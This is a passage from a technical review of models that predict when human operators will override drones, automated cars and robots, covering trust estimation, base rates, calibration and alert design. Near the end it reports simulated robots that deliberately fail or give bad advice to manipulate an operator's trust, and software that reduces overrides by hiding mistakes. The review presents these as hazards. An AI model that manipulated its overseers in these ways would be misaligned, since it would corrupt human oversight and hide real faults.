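If h is 0.02, the probability of at least one override over five windows is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. If h is 0.10, the probability is 1 − 0.90⁵, or about 41 percent.

In practice, h changes as the drone moves. If the drone is 210 metres off its route and gets 30 metres further away every second, h rises from 2 to 6 percent over the five windows, and the probability of an override is about 18 percent, compared with 10 percent if h stayed at 2 percent. A forecast several seconds ahead therefore needs an estimate of the drone's future position, which its planned route can supply.

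Each additional signal adds a term to the model. Giving a radio call a weight of −2 cuts h at 380 metres from 10 to 1.5 percent. With only these terms, a call multiplies the odds of an override by the same factor at every distance, but a busy operator may not notice the distance at all. An analyst can allow for that by adding the product of the two signals as another term, so that distance matters less during a call.

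The direct model needs data to estimate the weight of each signal. A recording with 30 overrides can support a few signals, but not the hundreds that a set of body sensors can produce. The direct model also doesn't account for earlier events unless the analyst adds a signal for them, such as the number of faults in the last ten minutes. Models based on trust already account for earlier faults, because those faults affect the current level of trust.

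### A preference that crosses a threshold

*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) uses the comparison between trust and self-confidence to model when operators change modes. In decision field theory, a preference builds up over time until it crosses a threshold, and then the person acts.

The model first updates the operator's belief B about how capable the automation is, then the operator's trust T:

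Bₙ = Bₙ₋₁ + (C − Bₙ₋₁) / m

Tₙ = (1 − s)Tₙ₋₁ + sBₙ + noise

Here C is the automation's real capability, m measures how poorly the display conveys it, and s sets how quickly trust follows belief. Self-confidence follows similar equations. The operator's preference for automatic control is trust minus self-confidence. An operator using automatic control takes over when this preference falls below −θ and hands control back when it rises above θ.

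Suppose trust starts at 1, self-confidence stays at 0.7, and a fault cuts the automation's capability from 1 to 0.2. The model results below leave out noise and use Gao and Lee's values for their more informative display (m = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27).

| Step after the fault | Belief | Trust | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
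| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.35 |

The operator takes over at the fourth step, or at the thirteenth when m = 10, the value for the less informative display.

If the fault then clears and the operator can see that it has, the operator hands control back after seven more steps, because the preference has to rise above +0.27. When the automation is off and the operator cannot see how it would perform, belief only drifts back towards its starting value. If it closes one-fiftieth of the gap per step, a rate that Gao and Lee tried, the return takes about 160 steps. This would help explain why Lee and Moray's operators stayed in manual control for so long.

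Because the preference is noisy, the model gives a probability of crossing the threshold, much like h. Gao and Lee set θ at 1.9 times the standard deviation of this noise, so the standard deviation is about 0.14. The chance that the preference falls below −0.27 at the next step is about 12 percent if its expected value is −0.10, and 44 percent if its expected value is −0.25.

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Faults affected either automatic or manual control, and participants heard either sounds linked to the state of the plant or unrelated noise. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in how much operators used automatic control, depending on the condition. But Gao and Lee chose several of the model's settings by searching for a good fit to the same data, so these percentages do not show how well it would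 predict the behaviour of new operators.

Their checks also suggest that the slow change in trust contributed little to the fit. In the condition where they varied the settings, the fit was 79 percent with the chosen values and 77 percent when trust followed belief immediately. Without a threshold, it fell to 6 percent, because most operators spent a whole trial in one mode and a model without a threshold switches back and forth.

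The model predicted the share of operators who spent a given part of each four-minute trial in automatic control. A model can predict that share correctly without predicting which operator will switch or when. To predict one pilot's next override, it would have to track that pilot's trust during the mission.

### One update of OPTIMo

OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, treats each takeover as evidence of the operator's trust. Xu (2016) tested it in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* with 21 roboticists and enthusiasts, who supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and forest paths. When the drone strayed, participants could take over with a gamepad. They earned points for covering the right ground, but at a tenth of the normal rate while steering by hand, which discouraged needless takeovers. They also pressed buttons to report whether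 their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and rated it after each session.

The software did not request the takeovers, so they were overrides. In some, the participant was only steering the drone to a new target, and OPTIMo treats these as having an outside cause.

OPTIMo divides the mission into windows, typically of three seconds, and keeps a probability for each of 300 levels of trust between 0 and 1. In each window it predicts how trust has changed from the drone's performance, then corrects the prediction using what the operator did. For one participant, the fitted model raised expected trust by 0.0064 after a window of good performance. It lowered expected trust by 0.0118 when the drone began to fail, and by 0.0089 in each further window of failure. (Xu defines the performance measure as a failure rate, but the worked examples treat 1 as good performance, and these figures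 follow the examples.)

For the same participant, the probability of a takeover is logistic, with

z = 131.2 − 157.1t − 9,887Δ + 83.84e

where t is trust, Δ is its change since the last window, and e is 1 when the participant is switching targets and 0 otherwise.

Suppose this participant's trust is exactly 0.900, and the drone has been following a coastline well but now loses it. Expected trust falls to 0.888, with a standard deviation of 0.005. At this level of trust, z is positive if trust has fallen by more than about 0.001. Nearly all the predicted trust values meet that condition, so the probability of a takeover is about 98 percent. If the drone had continued to perform well, the probability would have been about 7 percent.

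OPTIMo then updates its estimate using what the participant did. It multiplies the probability of each level of trust by the probability that someone at that level would have done the same, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the participant takes over, as expected, the estimate stays at about 0.888. If the participant leaves the drone alone, the estimate rises to about 0.901, because a large fall in trust becomes implausible. OPTIMo uses button presses and trust ratings in the same way. The updated estimate is the starting point for the next window.

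A change of 0.001 in the model's "trust" value is far too small for a person to report on a questionnaire, yet it separates a likely takeover from an unlikely one. For this participant, the value is close to a running total of the drone's recent performance. It may help predict takeovers, but it is weak evidence that a change in the participant's attitude caused them.

OPTIMo was trained on this participant's first five sessions, and its predictions of whether a takeover occurred were correct for 72 percent of the windows in the last five. This accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often the participant took over. If takeovers occurred in 28 percent of those windows, a program that never predicted a takeover would also be correct for 72 percent.

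Across all 21 participants, the typical error in predicted trust ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 with session-long windows. An older regression model fitted to all participants' data had an error of 0.14, but it needed an outside measure of performance that is not normally available during a mission.

Another of Xu's results favours the direct model. When participants repeated the same scenarios, their trust ratings changed, but their takeover rate did not differ significantly. They may have been reacting mainly to what the drone was doing, regardless of how much they trusted it overall. Trust can matter in other tasks. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) gives an example in which a person with low initial trust intervened when a robot clearing a table started with a wine glass.

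### Newer estimates of trust

OPTIMo needs a probability for everything it observes, which is hard to specify when drivers report their trust only occasionally. Jeevanandam and Jain's *Do You Trust It?* avoids this problem with an estimator that keeps a set of possible values for a driver's trust and perceived risk, without assigning probabilities to them. Participants could switch the automation on or off during a continuous simulated drive through light city traffic and construction zones, so switching it off was an override.

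The estimator starts with the values that fit the driver's first report. At each step it predicts how they could have changed, given the difficulty of the road, and widens the set to allow for error. It then keeps only the values that fit what the driver did. Suppose trust could be from 40 to 70 out of 100, and that at the current level of perceived risk this driver uses the automation only when trust is above 55. If the automation is still on, the set shrinks to between 55 and 70. New reports narrow it further. Drivers reported in steps of five, so a report of 60 means roughly 57.5 to 62.5, plus an allowance for error.

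If every value in the predicted set lies where the driver would switch the automation off, the model predicts an override. If only some of the values do, the prediction is inconclusive, and the model gives no probability that could trigger a warning at, say, 30 percent. If the allowances for error are too small, the driver's behaviour can rule out every value in the set. Jeevanandam and Jain demonstrated the estimator on participant data but left choosing these allowances and assessing the estimator's accuracy for future work.

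*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025) reports accuracy figures from a test in which twelve people monitored simulated software that looked for troop movements in satellite data. They could review its classifications and agree or disagree. Sensors recorded signals from their heart, breathing, skin and eyes, along with two kinds of brain activity. The participants also rated their trust every 45 seconds, which produced 2,304 ratings.

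The researchers calculated 680 measures from these recordings, the participants' clicks and their answers to background questionnaires. They used lasso regression to drop measures that added little, then fitted an ordinary linear model. On trials not used for fitting, the model accounted for 64 percent of the variance in trust ratings, with a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even after the selection, the models used an average of about 320 predictors for only 12 people. Some participants gave consistently high ratings and others consistently low ones, so background measures such as age could help the models tell participants apart. Part of the 64 percent may therefore reflect lasting differences between participants, which would not help predict when a given participant will lose trust.

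The model also used participants' agreement with the software to predict trust. That is sensible for estimating trust, but a model that predicts vetoes could use only earlier vetoes. Each trust estimate used signals from the 45 seconds before the rating, so the result shows how well the model estimates current trust, not how far ahead it can predict.

### Classifiers for drivers

Studies of automated driving often report higher scores, but many of them predict something other than an override. They commonly use the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that the model finds:

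F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Real-Time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* compares five classifiers in a driving simulator. The best used gradient boosting, which adds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It predicted drivers' trust from skin conductance, heart rate and eye movements with an F1 score of 89.1 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for a simpler method based on similar past examples. Drivers received eight takeover requests in each condition, and some conditions included false alarms or missed events. The classifier predicted trust, not overrides, and the experiment centred on takeovers that the car requested.

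An attention-based neural network for fully automated cars predicts something more relevant, namely whether drivers intend to take over when the car has not asked them to, for instance because they dislike how it drives. Attention lets a network give more weight to the most useful parts of its input. The model's precision was 0.982 and its F1 score 0.989, which implies a recall of about 0.996.

| Model | What it predicts | Is the target an override? | Result |
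|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Driver's trust | No | F1 of 0.891 |
| Attention-based network | Takeover on the driver's own initiative | Yes | F1 of 0.989 |
| Network for freeway exits | How drivers carry out a scheduled takeover | No | F1 of 0.993 |
| Cognitive model for freeway exits | Time taken to respond to a request | No | 97% of response time accounted for |

The two models for freeway exits cover takeovers that are known in advance. They could help designers decide how early the system should ask the driver to take over, but a driver who responds slowly to requests may still be quick to intervene without one.

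Drivers' intentions are also easier to predict in some experiments than in others. If people take over mainly at one alarming junction, a network can score well by recognising the junction. It would be useful on that road but would capture little about why the driver objected. A good test would include the same junction with and without a takeover, and takeovers in places that were not in the network's training data.

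### Disengagements of test cars

Records from self-driving test cars mix real overrides with other events. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes active disengagements, in which the car detects no problem but the safety driver switches the automation off, from passive ones, which the car initiates. Only the active ones can be overrides. California's reporting rules cover both kinds, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021). A model trained on all the reports would therefore partly learn to predict when the car detects its own faults.

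Most work on these records forecasts disengagement rates. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) forecasts disengagements from past ones in Waymo's public data, using models of how software becomes more reliable during testing. Such a forecast could supply the starting value b₀ for a new version of the software, but it does not predict whether the driver will intervene at the next junction. Both this paper and the 2020 paper warn that better software probably makes drivers less able to disengage it when they need to, so a falling rate could mean fewer errors or more missed overrides.

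In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) predict where driving software will do badly. They trained a camera-based driving model on recordings of human drivers and measured how far its choices differed from the humans'. They then trained a second model to predict that difference from the scene, so that a car could warn its driver early about a difficult place.

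Those recordings contain no overrides, but the difference score roughly measures one likely cause of them, an action that the operator would not have chosen. It might predict needless overrides as well as correct ones. For a drone, the comparison would have to use only what the operator could see.

Predicting an override also does not establish whether it would be correct. *DRARL* (2025) presents a method for finding the cause of a disengagement after it has happened. For each nearby road user, the method generates 1,000 possible future states from a model of past behaviour and checks whether what happened was extremely improbable. In one case, a pedestrian seemed likely to yield and then sped up. The method correctly identified 568 of 600 video frames (94.7 percent) from disengagements in which the driving software had not failed. At two frames a second, those frames cover only five minutes,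 and neighbouring frames are alike, so the success rate is less certain than one based on 600 independent cases. If the method holds up, analysts could use it to separate disengagements that follow a software failure from the rest and train a model for each group.

### Why rare overrides make scores misleading

A model can score well and still produce mostly false alarms, because overrides are rare. Suppose an override follows 1 percent of time windows. The model has a sensitivity of 90 percent (it flags 90 percent of those windows) and a specificity of 95 percent (it leaves 95 percent of the other windows unflagged). Over 10,000 windows, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 that precede an override and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900, so about 85 percent of its alarms are false.

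| | Override follows | No override follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 percent, are correct. The model's overall accuracy is 95 percent, lower than the 99 percent a program would get by never predicting an override.

The F1 score, which is 0.26 for this model, also depends on the base rate. Testing the same model on data in which half the windows preceded an override would have raised its precision to 95 percent and its F1 score to 0.92. Researchers often balance their data this way to make training easier, which is reasonable as long as they test the model at the real base rate.

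The same calculation applies to the attention-based network. If half of its test examples were takeovers, its scores imply false alarms in about 1.8 percent of the rest. At a base rate of 1 percent, only about 36 percent of its alarms would be right. The actual mix may have been different, but the F1 score alone does not show how often a pilot could rely on the network's alarms.

On the road, the base rate can be much lower. The 2021 reliability study gives about 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles for Pony AI's test cars and 0.6 for Zoox's. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a thousand miles is 12,000 ten-second windows, so even at Zoox's rate only one window in 20,000 contains a disengagement. If a model had 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, only about one in 1,100 of its alarms would correctly predict a disengagement.

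Designers can raise the alarm threshold. If that cut the sensitivity in the first example to 60 percent but raised the specificity to 99.5 percent, the model would produce 60 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, but it would miss 40 of every 100 overrides.

They can also limit predictions to moments when overrides are more common. Operators have little reason to intervene while a drone flies straight along its planned route, so a system could make predictions only after the drone turns, reports a fault or proposes an attack. Vetoes are a good target for this reason. In the earlier example where an operator overrode 135 of 1,000 proposals, a model with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity would be right in about 74 percent of its alarms.

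### Lead time and calibration

OPTIMo's published test does not show that it can predict a takeover early enough to be useful. To predict whether a participant took over in a given three-second window, the model used the drone's performance in that same window, along with any button the participant had pressed to report a change in trust. The takeover could have begun before some of that information arrived. To forecast a takeover, the model would have to estimate the next window's performance and trust in advance.

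Researchers should report a model's sensitivity at several lead times, all at the same false-alarm rate. A model can predict an override earlier from a drone's turn than from the operator's reaction to it, but it must then predict how the operator will respond to something they have not yet seen.

The rule for counting predicted overrides also affects how accurate a model appears. Each override usually has several windows before it, and a researcher might count it as predicted if the model raised an alarm in any of them. A model that raised alarms at random, with an independent 5 percent chance in each window, would still "predict" 23 percent of overrides that had five windows each. Researchers can make the comparison fair by applying the same rule to stretches of the mission without an override.

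A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that an override follows about 10 percent of the windows to which it gives a 10 percent chance of one. Calibration matters when a system has to weigh the harm an interruption does against the chance that it will help. A model can rank situations correctly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it gives 40 percent where the true figure is 4 percent.

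Balanced training data can cause this error. Suppose half of the training windows preceded an override but only 1 percent do in service. If nothing else differs, a prediction of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, should become

9 × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.09

which is a probability of about 8 percent. The correction is simple when the real base rate is known, but a new drone or a more dangerous mission can change it. The 2019 road-testing study offers a remedy for rates that applies here in principle. It measures how earlier forecasts missed the observed results and uses those errors to correct the next ones. A squadron could do the same with its own overrides after every few missions.

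Checking calibration takes a lot of data. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns a 10 percent probability of override to each of 200 independent windows, usually between 12 and 28 of them will contain an override. Overlapping windows carry less information, so the uncertainty is greater.

### New operators and new missions

Models of an operator's state often do much worse on people they were not trained on. The paper on the 2025 physiological trust model reports that the model's predictions worsened when all of a participant's data was held back from training. The main test, by design, included earlier trials by the same people.

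*Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on one driver's data with models trained on data from several drivers. Four men drove a partly automated Toyota Prius on public highways while a wristband recorded signals such as skin conductance, heart rate and movement. The models classified the driver's awareness into four levels. Average accuracy was 92.68 percent for the single-driver models and 54 percent for the multi-driver models.

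The target was awareness, so neither figure measures how well the signals predict overrides. The higher figure is probably inflated. Each example covered 30 seconds and started three seconds after the previous one, and the researchers assigned examples to training and testing at random. About nine in ten test examples therefore shared 27 seconds of data with an example in the training set. Training on the first part of a drive and testing on a later part would show how much of the advantage remains without this overlap.

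Xu's test of OPTIMo avoided that problem by keeping whole sessions together. But the last five sessions repeated the scenarios of the first five with the same participants, so the test didn't cover new operators or new missions. The test resembles the situation of a crew that practises a patrol in a simulator and then flies almost the same one.

The software would have no personal data on a squadron's new pilots. It could start with the average operator's override rate and adjust the estimate as evidence arrives. Suppose operators override in 2 percent of windows on average, and the designers give that average the weight of 500 windows. If a new pilot overrides in 30 of the first 500 windows, or 6 percent, the combined estimate is (10 + 30) / 1,000, or 4 percent. The estimate moves closer to the pilot's own rate as the pilot flies more. The same method can estimate how strongly a pilot reacts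 to a particular signal, though that takes longer to learn than an overall rate.

Overrides can be harder to predict for new missions than for new operators. A model trained on patrols may rely mainly on distance from the route, then fail on strike missions, where operators mostly veto targets. A model trained on one course may fit the bends of that course, much as drivers in the Army's convoy experiment seem to have learned theirs. If engineers improve the drone's software, a model trained on the old version will predict too many overrides. Analysts can check for these problems by leaving entire mission types and software versions out of the training data and testing the model on them.

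Researchers tested these models on drivers, students, plant operators and people supervising simulated robots. None of the results comes from military crews overriding real uncrewed vehicles, so they do not show how well a model would work in an operational manned-unmanned team. To measure a sensitivity of about 90 percent to within six percentage points in such a team, researchers would need roughly 100 overrides. At two overrides per hour, that would take 50 hours of missions, or more if most of the overrides came from the same few pilots.

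## What a system can do with a predicted override

Suppose the drone in the valley has just turned behind the ridge, and software estimates a 30 percent chance that the operator will override it in the next ten seconds. The software could mark the suspected radar on the map to show why the drone turned. It could also sound an alert, prepare the controls for a takeover, or switch to a route the operator is more likely to accept.

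The best response to a predicted override depends on whether the override would be correct, which the prediction does not show. If the detour is sound, marking the radar may be enough. If a faulty compass caused the turn, an alert or a quick handover would help more.

### How many false alarms each response can bear

Let q be the probability that an override is coming, B the gain from responding if it is, and C the cost of responding if it isn't. Responding pays on average when

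qB > (1 − q)C, or q > C / (B + C)

The values below are made up, in seconds of delay or of the operator's attention.

| Response | Gain if an override was coming | Cost of a false alarm | Respond when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare a handover in the background | 2 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Mark the reason on the map | 5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Sound an alert | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| Fly a different route | 10 | 20 | 67% |

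Overrides are rare, so even a fairly accurate model may be right in only about 15 percent of its alarms. With these values, that is enough to justify preparing a handover or marking the map, but not sounding an alert or changing the route. A system that sounds alerts often probably needs a higher limit for them, because people respond more slowly to warnings after several false ones.

To prepare for a handover, the software could show the drone's speed, height and attitude, point the camera along its path and postpone optional turns. The operator would then need less time to take over, and a false alarm would do almost no harm as long as the drone continued its task. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that a good interface suggests possible steps for an intervention and makes it obvious whether the automation has resumed.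 This is a design argument, and there is little direct evidence on how much such preparation would help a drone operator.

### Changing the explanation as trust changes

Experiments with fixed displays suggest that fuller explanations often improve decisions but can take longer to read. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) tested software that adjusted how much information it showed from one decision to the next, based on estimates of the person's trust and workload.

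Online participants searched 15 simulated buildings per mission. Before each search, a robot recommended light or heavy armour, and the participant accepted or vetoed the recommendation. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. Each building had a 50 percent chance of containing gunmen, and the robot was right 70 percent of the time, which participants did not know. With low transparency, they saw only the robot's finding and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger, and high transparency added both the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building.

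Accepting light armour without further information took an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for heavy armour. A participant who saw only the recommendation would therefore have done best to veto light armour every time, although 70 percent of those vetoes would have been needless. The images gave participants a chance to veto only the wrong recommendations.

Akash and colleagues fitted their model to data from 196 people who had used fixed displays. The model inferred trust from whether people accepted recommendations, and workload from how long they took. The software then chose the display that should give the best balance between correct decisions and fast ones. When correct decisions had most of the weight, it showed the thermal images to people who seemed to trust the robot very highly. This gave people more evidence when they were likely to accept a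 mistaken recommendation, which should encourage correct overrides.

In two further experiments with 197 participants in total, fixed high transparency led to the best decisions but slow ones. The adaptive displays fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both accuracy and speed. One version produced better decisions than fixed medium transparency, but people took longer to make them. A designer can use the method to choose a compromise between accuracy and speed, but the results do not show that it beats a well-chosen fixed display on both.

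The estimate of trust also adds less than it seems to. In the fitted model, people in the low-trust state rejected the recommendation 99.7 percent of the time, and people in the high-trust state accepted it 97.9 percent of the time. Being in the high-trust state is therefore almost equivalent to accepting the recommendation, so a model that used people's recent answers directly might have done about as well.

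### Alerts for likely overrides and alerts for useful ones

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested alerts based on predicted interventions, though with software that carries out tasks on websites. The researchers recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks with a web agent and trained language models to predict whether the user would intervene at each step. A new version of the agent then prompted the user only when its model predicted that an intervention was likely.

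The predictions were weak. On 251 test steps, the best model was right 85.3 percent of the time, exactly as often as a program that never predicted an intervention. Its F1 score for interventions was 0.302. These figures imply that it correctly predicted eight of 37 interventions and raised eight false alarms. The agent used a smaller model with a similar score, in versions adapted to different kinds of user.

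Even so, 16 people rated the new agent 36.8 percent higher on average than earlier users had rated the old one. Only four of the 16 had used both. The old agent had asked for confirmation more often, so people may have liked the new one because it interrupted them less, regardless of how well it timed its prompts. The study measured opinions, and users who are interrupted less may also catch fewer mistakes.

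Alerts can instead depend on whether help would be useful, regardless of whether the operator was about to intervene. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained such a policy on 134 simulated missions. The policy tended to request help when it predicted that the robot would make little progress alone but more with a new waypoint from a person. Twenty participants then supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, and they also checked objects it had detected.

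| Average per 10-minute session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored, square metres | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating, 0 to 100 | 52 | 44 | 39 |

The fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that the learned policy cut unsuccessful alerts from about nine per session to four. The alerts seem to have helped without much changing participants' trust in the robot, which did not differ significantly between the conditions.

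Jiang and colleagues checked whether the robot might have freed itself by replaying 40 robot states in simulation, each with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95 percent interval 6.5 to 9.0). However, the help came from a model of human operators that always responded immediately.

An intervention the robot requests does not count as an override, so a system that often asks for help could report fewer overrides even if its operators stepped in as much as before.

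### Flip-Team and the cost of switching

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) proposes Flip-Team, a method for deciding when control should switch between a human and an autonomous controller. Only one of them has control at any moment, but both try to minimise the same total cost, which combines control errors, control effort and the cost of switching. An attempt by the human to switch costs *h*, for instance in attention, and a request by the controller to switch costs *a*.

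Control passes from the human to the autonomy only if both agree. They can also agree to pass control from the autonomy to the human, at a cost of h + a. The human can instead attempt an override alone at a cost of h, but it succeeds only with probability p, which Banik and Hovakimyan call the override propensity. If D is the future cost the team would save under human control, the choices compare as follows.

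| Choice while the autonomy has control | Expected net saving |
|---|---|
| Leave it in control | 0 |
| Attempt an override | pD − h |
| Agree on a handover | D − h − a |

An override is better than doing nothing when D is greater than h/p, and better than an agreed handover when D is less than a/(1 − p). There are values of D that meet both conditions only if p is above the threshold

p* = h / (h + a)

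With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, p* is 0.6. If p is 0.7, a lone override is the best choice when D is between 0.43 and 0.67, and an agreed handover is best when D is larger. If p is 0.4, a lone override is never the best choice, but an agreed handover is best once D exceeds 0.5.

Banik and Hovakimyan describe p* as the lowest propensity at which human intervention is worthwhile. That is too broad, because an agreed handover can be worthwhile at any value of p. They suggest alerting the operator or making switching easier when p is below p*. If p stays above p*, they suggest the operator may be intervening too much and designers could build trust in the autonomy. Building trust could be dangerous if the drone is unreliable, since p does not measure whether the operator's overrides are correct.

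For use during a mission, Flip-Team keeps a running estimate of p:

p̂ₖ = λp̂ₖ₋₁ + (1 − λ)oₖ

Here oₖ is 1 if the human overrides at step k and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how slowly the estimate changes. If λ is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.50, one override raises it to 0.55, and five later steps without an override lower it to 0.32. A step counts only if the autonomy has control and has not requested a handover.

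This estimate measures how often the operator chooses to override, but the cost calculation depends on the chance that an attempted override takes effect. If an operator overrides in one step out of 50 and always succeeds, p should be 1, but the estimate will average about 0.02. Software that compared this estimate with a threshold of 0.6 would keep alerting an operator whose overrides all work.

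Banik and Hovakimyan tested Flip-Team on a simulated quadrotor descending to a target height, with the switching costs given above. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs.

| Strategy | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always autonomous | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human control whenever the error exceeds a limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

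Flip-Team's cost was 6 percent lower than that of constant human control and 11 percent lower than that of constant autonomy. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35 and 47 percent, which do not match these results. The paper also attributes the poor result of switching on error alone to unnecessary switches, but that strategy switched only about half as often as Flip-Team.

The "human" in these runs was a second controller that corrected errors faster at a higher cost. Banik and Hovakimyan set p in advance to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4 for successive parts of the descent and gave these values to Flip-Team, so this test did not cover the running estimate. The descent took three seconds, and a real operator might not notice a problem in that time.

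The simulated human also kept attempting overrides early in the descent, when p was 0.3, although the threshold rules out a lone override as the optimal choice at that value. The published switching rule omits the upper limit on D, which may explain this. The method helps designers think about switching costs, but the test provides little evidence of how much it would save with a real operator.

### Planning around likely overrides

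A system can also change its plan to make an override less likely. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen and colleagues tested this with a robot that cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. For each object, a person could let the robot continue or pick the object up themselves. The team scored one point for each bottle the robot moved, two for the can, three for the glass and nothing for any object the person moved.

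One version of the robot started with the glass because it was worth the most. The other used a model of trust to predict interventions, so it started with the bottles and left the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 people, this order reduced interventions by 31 percent for the glass and 54 percent for the can. With a real robot and 20 people, it reduced them by 71 percent for the glass and 100 percent for the can. The robot never dropped anything in either experiment, so every intervention was unnecessary and preventing one always raised the score.

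Most of this benefit may not require a model of trust. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two versions. The model that included trust fitted the earlier data on interventions only slightly better than one without it, with a log-likelihood of −153.4 compared with −156.4. By a common rule of thumb, each extra parameter should raise the log-likelihood by at least one, and the trust model has at least three more. Designers could perhaps get much of the same effect by starting a new drone on tasks where a mistake would matter little.

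Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, applied a similar method to the routes of automated cars. They used answers from 100 online participants to predict takeovers, then put 22 people in a driving simulator. Half took a route planned to account for changing trust, and half took one that ignored it. The first group generally gave more positive answers in a survey after the drive. However, the planner assumed that the car could safely handle every incident, so it did not account for correct takeovers.

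### Fewer overrides, more missed errors

Preventing overrides can do harm if the system makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues showed this by simulating a robot that failed with the glass nine times in ten. A success earned three points and a failure lost nine, so letting the robot try scored 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, while an intervention scored zero.

In this simulation, the robot that maximised the team's score reached for the can first, to see whether the person would step in. If the person did not, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to lower the person's trust and make them more likely to intervene at the glass. It averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust. Lowering trust helped here, but deliberate failures would be a bad idea for a drone, because the operator could no longer tell real faults from staged ones. A drone can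 instead show the operator that a sensor is unreliable, whereas the robot arm could not speak.

Software designed to reduce overrides could also make mistakes look normal. The operator in the earlier example stops 40 of 50 wrong proposals and 95 of 950 right ones. If designers rewarded the software for avoiding overrides, the total might fall from 135 to 60, of which 20 were correct. A report that counted only overrides would show a 56 percent improvement. But missed overrides would have risen from 10 to 30, while needless ones fell from 95 to 40. The change would therefore help only if a missed override did less than 2.75 times as much harm as a needless one.

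A planner can exploit an operator's distrust. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear in a building that may contain a threat. In one of its models, a person who distrusts the robot does the opposite of what it recommends. If such a person follows the robot's advice only 20 percent of the time, the robot can get them to wear the gear 80 percent of the time by advising against it. The person's overrides would then be correct only because the robot gave bad advice on purpose.

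To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus for actions that gain trust to the planner's reward, and made it larger early in the mission. They report that this built trust in the simulation without much loss of performance. No people took part, so the result depends on whether real operators behave like the simulated ones. A bonus for trust can also backfire when the system is unreliable, as it did for the robot that maximised trust at the table. A better reward would probably count the harm from both missed and needless overrides, although designers would first have to estimate both.

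Another safeguard is to show the operator what the system is about to do and treat an override as useful information. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students could see an agent's predicted path on the screen and were told to intervene if it looked unsafe or illegal, or differed from what they wanted. The students had practised until they completed ten successful runs in a row, so their experience is weak evidence about how a busy pilot would do.

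### Predictions that change the operator's behaviour

When a system acts on a prediction, it can change the behaviour that its model learned from. Suppose a model correctly predicts overrides at 100 turns behind ridges, and explaining the turns by marking the radar on the map prevents 70 of them. The log will then show only 30 overrides. If engineers retrain the model on this log without recording which turns were explained, it will predict fewer overrides there. The software may then stop marking the radar, and the needless overrides will return.

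Alerts can also cause the overrides they are meant to predict. If an alert makes an operator look at a drone and redirect it, the prediction will seem correct in the log, even if the operator would otherwise have left the drone alone. A model retrained on such cases may raise even more alerts.

Operators may also stop watching for problems that the software does not flag. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' experiment said alerts reduced their need to monitor the robot continuously. That probably helped lower their workload, but it also makes a missed alert more serious. The best web model missed 29 of the 37 interventions in its test. If users came to wait for prompts from a model like that, they could overlook most of the problems they now catch themselves.

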